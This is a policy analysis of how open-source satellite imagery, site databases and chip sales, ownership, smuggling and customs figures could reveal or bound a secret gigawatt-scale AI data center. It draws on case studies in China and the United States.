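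The dates make that description doubtful. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* says that SatVu's first satellite operated from June to December 2023, and the BBC's *HotSat-1* reported that its camera had failed. HotSat-2 did not launch until March 2026. If the image came from one of SatVu's own satellites, it must have been about two years old when released. It may still accurately show the mine in 2023, but it doesn't demonstrate that SatVu can monitor a site in real time.

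SatVu also gives no meter readings or operator records to confirm which parts of the mine were running. The basic claim is plausible, because a transformer under load should look warmer than an idle one. Estimating megawatts from that warmth is harder. On the assumptions used earlier, only about 1 percent of the reference site's heat would leave as extra infrared radiation from the cooling equipment, and that share would change with wind, weather and the design of the machines. SatVu has not published a power estimate made from a thermal image and checked against a known load.

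SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says thermal images can show that a data center has started up days or weeks before any announcement, but it gives no example of an operator later confirming a start date that SatVu had already detected. It also claims to provide oversight "regardless of weather," but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

A site that sends its heat into a river or the sea would have little warm equipment outside, but thermal cameras can also show warm water. The National reported that SatVu's images of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site showed increased activity as river water cooled the reactors.

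### Searching without an address

In the cases above, the analysts already had an address. FAS says optical images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Large sites cover a lot of ground, but their buildings can look generic, and the surrounding equipment varies between companies and countries.

Epoch AI's search in Madison County, Mississippi, shows how much a small clue helps. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in the county, Epoch's researchers looked through images, spotted a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The report narrowed the search to about 1,900 square kilometers, roughly one five-thousandth of the area of China. Knowing the company also helped, because Amazon repeats its designs. A state's only secret site might not resemble any that analysts have on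 file.

A rival government could afford to search a much larger area. FAS lists commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million, less than half a percent of the cost of building the reference site. Free Sentinel-2 images could first narrow the search to places where someone had cleared several square kilometers in the last few years. Thermal images are much less practical for searching, because each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers and a single pass over China would take 600,000 scenes.

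The hard part is deciding which of the many large construction sites deserve attention, and computers might do some of that sorting. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program to test whether satellite images are enough to recognize data centers. The available account of his results is in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on how countries might verify AI agreements. The program detected every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

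Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the pattern to cooling equipment. A 10 MW AI facility can fit in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building is unusual. The reference site uses a hundred times as much power, and its main buildings would cover far more ground. Cooling towers would be less unusual there, since 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, but few buildings of any size need 40 towers.

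The 100 percent figure is uncertain because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how Clymer built the program or how many data centers above 10 MW he tested. If he tested 20 and the program found them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If he tested 100, the lower limit would be 97 percent. The misses are also a small sample, since a program that detected half of all sites below 10 MW would still miss four in a row about one time in 16.

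They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters just as much in a search. Suppose a country had 100,000 industrial buildings large enough to consider, and one of them was the secret site. A program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 1,000 false candidates. Analysts could work through that many, especially if they also knew where the high-voltage lines ran, but a 10 percent false-alarm rate would leave them about 10,000 to check.

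A test on known sites also leaves out the hard cases, because owners rarely try to hide commercial data centers and the sites researchers know about may be the easiest to recognize. A fair test would include sites whose builders had tried to conceal them, along with thousands of smelters, warehouses, cold stores and other look-alikes. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on a single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but that intelligence agencies might do better and deliberate concealment would make detection harder.

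### What images say about purpose

Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation on the same site. FAS adds that a big building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. These signs work well on American commercial sites, but a state could avoid some of them without elaborate disguise by leaving out most of the generators, putting the substation indoors, or cooling the halls with outside air, as Amazon does.

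Thermal images add little to identification. SatVu advertises its services to the data center industry with an image of a bitcoin mine, which has warm chillers and transformers, as an AI data center would. SatVu also plans to use the same kind of images to monitor steel and cement plants, DataCentreNews UK reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that infrared could reveal a steady temperature throughout the day, which would fit a data center running around the clock, but an aluminum smelter or a mine also runs around the clock. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they warn that either might be mistaken for industrial buildings.

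The chips are indoors, where none of the sensors described here can detect them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose 2024 argument FAS cites, doubted the value of satellite images for tracking computing power, partly because it is so hard to determine the number and type of chips from them. FAS accepts that images cannot show the chips directly but considers them useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. These positions are compatible, because an analyst could be fairly confident that a campus has about a gigawatt of cooling and still not know whether it trains AI models, let alone whose.

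A rival would therefore want another way to check a suspicious building. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), overhead pictures are more useful for uncovering secret data centers when inspectors can also visit suspicious sites. A state hiding a project is unlikely to invite inspectors unless a treaty requires it to. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips and their supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centers, because only a few companies can make the chips.

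## What open-source analysts have found so far

Open-source analysts have located nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the best available estimate. But in almost every case, an owner, an official or a newspaper had already mentioned the site, and the analysts used images to confirm and measure it. None of the sites described below had a builder who was trying to hide its existence from a foreign state.

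### How much of the world's AI computing analysts have located

Epoch AI opened its database of AI data centers on 4 November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. Those sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI put at about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million that chip makers had delivered by then. By 16 September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

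| Date | Sites covered | Estimated share of global AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Late November to 3 December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The share tripled in ten months. Over the next eleven weeks the analysts added 13 sites, but the share rose by only two percentage points, probably because the new sites were smaller and chip makers kept shipping chips.

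Epoch AI calculates these percentages by comparing the computing capacity at the sites it tracks with its own estimate of all the AI chips sold worldwide. Both numbers are uncertain, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the latest share runs from 30 to 79 percent.

Epoch AI leaves out some of the missing share on purpose. It mostly excludes sites that began running before 2024, and it includes American sites only if they will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete. Smaller sites are also harder to find, and together they could hold a lot of chips. Other sites are missing because no news story, rumor or existing database mentions them.

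Chinese sites are also scarce in the database, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the data, reports that only three of the 86 sites were in China and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

The sites that Epoch AI doesn't cover have enough capacity to include a secret gigawatt site. Epoch AI counts 15.7 GW of IT power at its 99 sites. If that is 46 percent of the total, and the chips elsewhere are about as efficient, the other sites have about 18 GW, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 37 GW. The 1 GW reference site would be about 3 percent of the world total on the central estimate, far too little to show up as a discrepancy.

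Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story, someone else's database or a social media post. Its researchers occasionally find one from images alone. For example, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, though they already knew a technology company was building there.

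### Chinese data centers in Chinese documents

The broadest public survey of Chinese sites is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organization. It relied on text and identified 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two of the 207 were outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines.

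Strider searched for sites that Chinese sources described as an "intelligence computing center" or a "supercomputing center." To be included, a site also had to have been publicly announced before March 2025, and authoritative Chinese sources had to link it to deep learning, machine learning or similar services. Where it could, Strider recorded each site's address, status, computing capacity and the organizations involved.

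This method found far more Chinese sites than Epoch AI's, but it depends entirely on what Chinese organizations chose to publish. A secret site, or one that its owner described as a factory, could not have met the criteria.

The survey probably missed some public sites too. An analyst at a research center linked to China's industry ministry said China had finished or begun building more than 250 AI computing centers by mid-2024. Strider's list has at least 43 fewer, even though it covers a later period. Different definitions may explain part of the gap.

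The survey also measures computing capacity poorly, because its total combines working computers with planned ones. Strider and SCSP counted more than 750 exaflops (750 billion billion operations a second) across 184 sites, over seven times China's 2025 target for AI, but nearly half of the 207 sites were still only plans.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Analysts used images as well as documents to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a broad search of AI data centers in China's main computing hubs, followed by a close look at the largest candidates. The Chinese government had publicly named Inner Mongolia as one of those hubs in a 2021 plan. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Huawei's documents indicated that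 the campus had servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

The analysts found the site through documents and used images to work out which parts of it mattered. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense rows of cooling equipment on their roofs. The analysts counted and measured this equipment and estimated that the four buildings could support up to 286 MW of IT power.

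At three of the four buildings they also found signs of operation, such as colored fringes on the fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. For the fourth, they relied on a local government announcement that the building had passed a completion filing around 23 September 2026, and allowed three more months for installing the servers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has only 170 MW of working IT power. The estimate leaves out the fourth building and assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the entire Horinger New Area. Nobody has published the rate for Huawei's own buildings. A government that gave one project priority for its chips could presumably fill every rack.

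The computing capacity is less certain still, because Cottier and Bye had to infer the chip types from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip starts work about four months after it is sold. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The central estimate for Horinger is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI then estimated at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later figure of 1.48 million would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent. Horinger's share of Colossus 2's IT power was higher, at 18 percent, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. A rival that measured the power of a site like this correctly but assumed it used Nvidia's chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

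The images let analysts work out when the site was built but did not give the public early warning. According to Epoch AI, construction of the first AI building began in June 2025, 17 months before the detailed study came out in November 2026. An intelligence service reading the same announcements could have begun watching in October 2023.

Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The reference site would have roughly ten times Horinger's computing capacity, and they found nothing on that scale. But they looked mainly where China had openly encouraged companies to build, so their search provides little evidence about whether a secret site exists elsewhere.

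### The Envision Galaxy campus at Ulanqab

The city of Ulanqab, about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, has become one of China's main locations for AI data centers. The Chinese energy company Envision is building its Galaxy campus there, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني* ("The Chinese Stargate") summarizes an investigation in which Al Jazeera's open-source unit followed the work using satellite images. In July 2025 the site was farmland with a small village. About 15 months later, in late October 2026, Envision handed over a first phase of about 200 MW to its customers. Stargate Abilene took 16 months to reach a similar stage.

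Envision had publicized the project before Al Jazeera's account appeared. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported the company's announcement that the campus had begun operating on 6 August 2026. *Envision Galaxy Campus*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, lists the developer and the industrial zone and gives April 2025 as the planned start of construction. The images showed that the land was still farmland three months later, so construction began later than planned.

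Analysts know much less about how large the campus is today. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it complete in August and China's largest AI computing park. But Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* puts the first phase at 120 MW, or 6 percent of the plan. The October figure of 200 MW may reflect more installed equipment or a different way of counting. The planned total also varies between sources, and Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* puts it at up to 3 GW. None of the published accounts independently estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment, so the images confirm how quickly Envision built the site but not how much computing it contains.

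Ulanqab's data center buildup as a whole is public. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* reports that the city has signed 109 computing projects and that President Xi Jinping visited its main data center zone in October 2026. A farmer told CNA that developers had begun asking villagers for land about two years earlier. An official at the zone said the zone had 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 construction workers, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*.

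Even in Ulanqab, analysts often cannot tell who uses a building. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the computing capacity of another campus in the city but lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, only as a "speculative" owner and user of the chips there. Outsiders learned of a possible DeepSeek data center from a job advertisement for work in Ulanqab. Bloomberg then reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek planned to add 1 GW there.

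Adding a gigawatt site would more than double the computing industry's electricity use even in a major hub such as Ulanqab. The city's computing industry used 4.3 TWh in 2025, according to Global Times, or about 490 MW on average. The reference site would use 6.8 to 9.1 TWh a year.

### Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio

Analysts did not have to discover the location of Prometheus, because Meta has been building data centers in New Albany since 2017. Builders began clearing land for Prometheus's first two buildings in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, when nothing on the ground could have identified the site as a giant AI project. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Prometheus as a supercluster of more than 1 GW on 14 July 2025.

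Regulatory documents revealed part of the plan before Zuckerberg announced it. *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, a profile by the energy-project tracking firm Cleanview, says that Meta applied to the Ohio Power Siting Board in the first quarter of 2025 for permission to build a gas plant. The 200 MW plant, Socrates South, would supply only Meta's data center. The board approved it on 9 June, five weeks before Zuckerberg's announcement, and approved an identical second plant in September.

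Analysts could then check progress against the permit, which lists 15 gas turbines and 15 piston engines for each plant. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) counted exhaust stacks in satellite images and found seven turbines in place at Socrates South in January 2026 and ten in March. In early April Cleanview saw all 15, although only nine looked finished. From these counts, analysts could tell when power would be available for six large tents beside the plant, where Meta was installing computers.

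The best evidence that the computers were running was infrared drone video from 31 August 2026. It showed turbines with a combined capacity of 138.8 MW operating at Socrates South, about 69 percent of the plant's rated capacity. The roof vents were bright on four of the six tents, or 67 percent, and dark on the other two. The two percentages agreed well, and Epoch AI counted the four tents as operational. A thermal satellite with high enough resolution might detect similar differences.

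Prometheus also shows why images alone would give a rival an incomplete account. The campus consists of Meta's own buildings, tents, and halls owned by the data center companies QTS and Vantage, spread along the length of a business park that also holds Amazon and Microsoft sites. Epoch AI used land-use maps and regulatory filings as well as images to identify which buildings belonged to the project.

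Forecasts have been less reliable than observations. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. At the end of August it estimated that the site had 471 MW of IT power, or roughly 570 to 660 MW for the whole facility using its standard ratios. Colossus 2 and Abilene also reached 1 GW later than Epoch AI had forecast. A rival watching a secret site would not be misled by a company schedule, but it would know less about the builder's plans.

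Permits can mislead too. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, just across the state border. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* says groups suing the company in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The company was adding turbines throughout the spring, which explains some of the difference.

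In March, the regulator issued a permit for 41 permanent generators with about 1.2 GW of capacity, but the company had not installed any of them by May. Instead, the site had trailer-mounted turbines that could generate about 1.3 GW and that the regulator considered exempt from permits for up to a year. Someone relying on the permit would therefore have estimated the capacity almost correctly, but from generators that had not been installed.

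In June 2026 Epoch AI compared its images with SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing. The phases in that filing add up to at least 830 MW for the servers alone, which corresponds to about 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW. The IT power, cooling and turbine figures agree to within about 10 percent. However, the filing described the last phase as a future expansion, so the comparison checks whether the company had finished that phase rather than testing the estimates against metered power use.

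### Two opposite biases

Analysts would do worse against a government that wanted to hide a site than they did in these cases. Envision wanted customers and publicity, Meta needed permits, and SpaceX had to describe its business to investors. A secret national project could avoid most of the announcements and public filings that led analysts to these sites. Some American developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, but those agreements do not hide a campus from satellites or stop construction workers from talking.

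The record also includes only the sites analysts have found, and nobody has a list of the ones they missed. Epoch AI's coverage estimate partly fills this gap, but it gives only a total, so it cannot show whether the missing capacity is in hundreds of ordinary buildings or a few secret ones.

Not all of the published studies are independent. A contributor to Epoch AI's database wrote the FAS study on satellite images, using information that Epoch's other researchers had collected. If that group shares a blind spot, such as overlooking campuses that don't look like American ones, a second study from the same group may not reveal it.

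Public analysts have far less to work with than a major intelligence service. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger for the three years since land clearing began, and six of Prometheus. A state could photograph either campus many times a month, and it also has intercepts and informants. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says that insiders have a lot of proprietary data that most people lack, and he presents Epoch AI's database as a public resource to help fill the gap. His team was not set up to hunt for secret military or government sites.

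Public analysts' measurements are a fair minimum for what a rival could learn about a site it has already located. Their record of finding sites is a much weaker guide to a rival's ability to find them, because it contains almost no examples of anyone locating a site without relying on announcements or permits.

The closest public case to deliberate concealment is a set of data centers planned in the deserts of Xinjiang, in western China. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) describes a Bloomberg investigation into the plans. The companies hoped to use about 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale to China, so they had good reason to avoid American attention. Bloomberg still found the plans in investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 data center projects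 in the last quarter of 2024, and about 70 percent of the computing capacity was to go into a single compound.

People familiar with American investigations into chip exports told Bloomberg that they had not known of plans on this scale. They also doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many chips, and American officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Bloomberg's documents showed what the companies intended to buy, and by June 2025 at least seven of the projects were under construction or had won contracts for AI computing. The sources' surprise suggests that a government can overlook plans available to anyone who reads the right Chinese records. American intelligence agencies may still have known about the plans, since officials with secret information would have had little reason to share it with a reporter.

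## Counting chips: what production and trade figures reveal

A government that builds a secret gigawatt site must still obtain hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and only a few companies can make them. An analyst can therefore start from the supply of chips instead of searching for buildings. The analyst estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold, subtracts those with known owners, and treats the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding. This works even when roofs or clouds block the view from satellites. But the remainder in published estimates is large enough to fill at least one reference site, and knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is.

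### Few makers, and what they disclose

Chips can be counted because their production is so concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the computing. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the logic to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need, though China is starting to produce its own. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no country can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such a factory is too large and complex. A hidden project would therefore have to use chips from plants that others already watch.

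Epoch AI counts chips mainly from what buyers pay for them. Its dataset, described by You, Somala and Edelman in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, it divides revenue by average prices to get the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes quarterly estimates of the wafers, packaging and memory that went into the leading designers' chips. These estimates offer a rough check, since large memory purchases with no matching chip sales would suggest that someone was making chips without reporting them. However, the wafer estimates cover only TSMC, so they miss the logic chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes for Huawei.

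### What is left after the subtraction

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the chips sold in recent years to the companies that bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten use its totals, which run to the end of 2025.

| | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
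| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

The unit for these figures must be H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them "chips." Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. The unit matters most for China, which uses many weaker chips. China has received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips since 2022 but less than 10 percent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarizes Epoch AI's import data.

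The two untraced rows add up to about 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of this with more work, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That figure rests on their judgment of how much analysts could trace, and nobody has done the tracing.

Much of the "other" row is probably ordinary business. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in it, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. But the row also includes what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI," meaning projects that national governments champion and companies usually own. Sales to these projects made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. A secret national project in a country allied with the United States could be counted in that category without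 looking unusual.

The totals are also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. If growth was steady, the 20.2 million at the end of 2025 would have become about 33 million by mid-2026, and the untraced remainder would have grown from a million to about 1.6 million if its share stayed the same. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

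### How many chips a gigawatt holds

To compare the remainder with the reference site, an analyst needs to know how much power each H100-equivalent uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers old and new chips at one campus. The site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, or 1.19 kilowatts each. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW by July 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each, because Google will probably fill the new buildings with more efficient chips. At those two rates, 1 GW of IT power would support about 0.8 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

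The top of that range depends on chips that Google has not yet installed. With chips running today, the range is the 0.8 to 1.2 million given earlier for New Carlisle and Abilene, so an unexplained remainder of about a million does not rule out one reference site. A site full of 2028 chips would hold more than twice as many H100-equivalents, but its builder would buy them in 2027 and 2028, so the fair comparison is with the remainder then.

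A hidden gigawatt site would need all the remaining chips in one place, which is unlikely if small cloud companies hold most of them. The subtraction shows that one such site was possible at the end of 2025 but ten were not, unless known companies were hiding them.

### How soft the remainder is

The errors in Epoch AI's estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips are large compared with one site. Nvidia doesn't publish what each big customer buys, so Epoch AI combines Nvidia's broad disclosures with analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. It estimates that Oracle bought 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, or just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months, so each percentage point was about 67,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11 to about 13 percent because 11 percent looked too low given Meta's capital spending. That adjustment moved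 about 130,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the reference site, from unknown owners to Meta.

Chip counts are more reliable for companies that publish a lot about their operations, which a secret project would not do. The cloud company CoreWeave discloses its power capacity every quarter and gave its number of GPUs before it went public. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate CoreWeave's fleet and calculated that the company should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

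Some chips in the totals are not in use. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. Other chips have failed or been retired. A rival that found a gap between the totals and the chips at known sites would have to rule out these explanations before concluding that a secret site existed.

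A more basic weakness is that the method tracks who owns chips, and Epoch AI does not try to record where each company keeps them or who uses them. A secret American project could use chips that Google or Microsoft had bought, with the company's agreement, and all of them would still count as traced. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing, or more than 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A reference site with a million H100-equivalents would take about 7 percent of their total.

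A rival could narrow this gap by matching each owner's purchases to its known sites. Epoch AI did this for Oracle to check its own figures, and estimated that about 250,000 of the 500,000 H100-equivalents Oracle bought in the first nine months of 2025 went to Abilene. That left about 250,000 to account for at Oracle's other sites, including those where it rents computing to other customers. Doing the same for every large owner would show which had bought far more chips than their known buildings could hold.

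### Smuggled chips

American rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have an incentive to move them there. Smuggled chips appear in the sales totals, but under the wrong owner. Epoch AI assumes that they did not come from the largest customers' purchases, so most would be in the "other" row, not in China's 1.12 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure averages two calculations, one of chips leaving legal trade and one of chips on sale inside China.

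Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been smuggled by starting with indictments and press investigations, which alleged the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. It lowered that total to account for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a figure influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, but the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

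Epoch AI based its second calculation on chips on sale, multiplying the number of sellers that reporters had found by the number of chips each might handle. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and for 2025 it widened both ranges. This gave a total of 700,000 chips for the two years. The two calculations agree fairly well, but they share some evidence, and the second relies heavily on a similar estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000.

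Even at the median estimate, the smuggled chips would not fill a reference site built with Nvidia chips, and they went to many buyers. The largest alleged scheme, in which employees of the server maker Supermicro are accused of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents. A government would need nearly six schemes of that size to reach 800,000. Large orders also attract attention. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, a broker's $120 million equipment order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI counts the order as 2,400 chips, and a reference site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips would need about 200 times as many.

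For example, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though that remains an allegation. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's complex ownership may have links to China. C4ADS says its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months of government records and only chips named in those records.

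### What customs records add

Exporters and importers each file customs records, so an analyst can compare the two sides of a trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, but it isn't proof, because countries also record goods in transit differently. Servers and networking for the reference site would cost $26 billion, so buying everything through such a route would leave a gap about eight times as large.

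A sudden jump in trade can also be a clue. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier. The researcher Lennart Heim noticed the jump in public statistics. But Malaysia was also building data centers, and the figures alone could not show how much of the increase was for them.

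Chip trade statistics alone are a poor guide to how many chips a country has, because customs officers record a chip that arrives inside a server or a phone as part of that device. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States reports importing only about $40 billion of chips a year, or 3 percent of world imports, although it uses about a quarter of the world's chips. An analyst looking for AI chips therefore has to track servers as well.

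The American government may soon have better records. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips for data centers outside the United States. According to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, suppliers need a license if Chinese companies can use more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s at such a site. Most advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries will also need a license, and exporters must report the exempt shipments monthly. ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce the rule. Proposed international chip registries would go further.

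### China's own chips

A secret Chinese project could avoid foreign suppliers by using domestic chips, whose number is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates Huawei's sales at about 1.25 million chips, equivalent to 700,000 H100s. Nine smaller Chinese makers add about 204,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's sales data omit.

Production in a given year can be a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can assemble, because the company stockpiled parts before export controls stopped it. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes this stockpile, which included HBM and dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million dies made at TSMC, and that these supplied its output in 2024 and 2025. An estimate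 of that output based only on production at Chinese factories would have missed most of it. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post, estimated that Huawei had enough parts for 1.1 million of its Ascend 910C chips. In a single system, these would have matched the finished Abilene campus, though according to the post Huawei was much more likely to sell them in smaller lots.

The stockpile was finite, so Huawei now depends more on SMIC. Outsiders do not know what share of SMIC's chips work. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's commentary by Heffernan, cites a CNAS estimate that 26 percent of SMIC's most advanced output is usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. If the true figure were 40 percent, the same number of wafers would yield over 50 percent more usable chips. Memory sets a firmer limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce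 less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough HBM.

Huawei's weaker chips need more power for the same computing, which makes it easier to find enough of them to fill a gigawatt site. At the Horinger campus, each H100-equivalent uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, so a 1 GW site would hold only about 480,000 H100-equivalents, well below the range for Nvidia or Google chips. China could fill the reference site with about two-thirds of the chips Huawei had sold by early 2026, without smuggling any. An analyst who assumed that every gigawatt needs at least 0.8 million H100-equivalents might wrongly conclude that China lacked the chips.

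### Why estimates of China's total differ

Published estimates of China's computing capacity range from about 1.1 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owners | end of 2025 | 1.1 million | no | no |
| Epoch AI, owners plus smuggling | end of 2025 | 1.8 million | yes | no |
| ChinaTalk, supply | April 2026 | 2.8 million | yes | yes |
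| IFP | 2026 | 4.6 million | yes | yes |

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. ChinaTalk's supply estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It consists of about 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Without the rented chips, it comes to 1.8 million, which matches the sum of Epoch AI's two figures. The two totals are not fully independent, though, because ChinaTalk took most of its sales data from Epoch AI.

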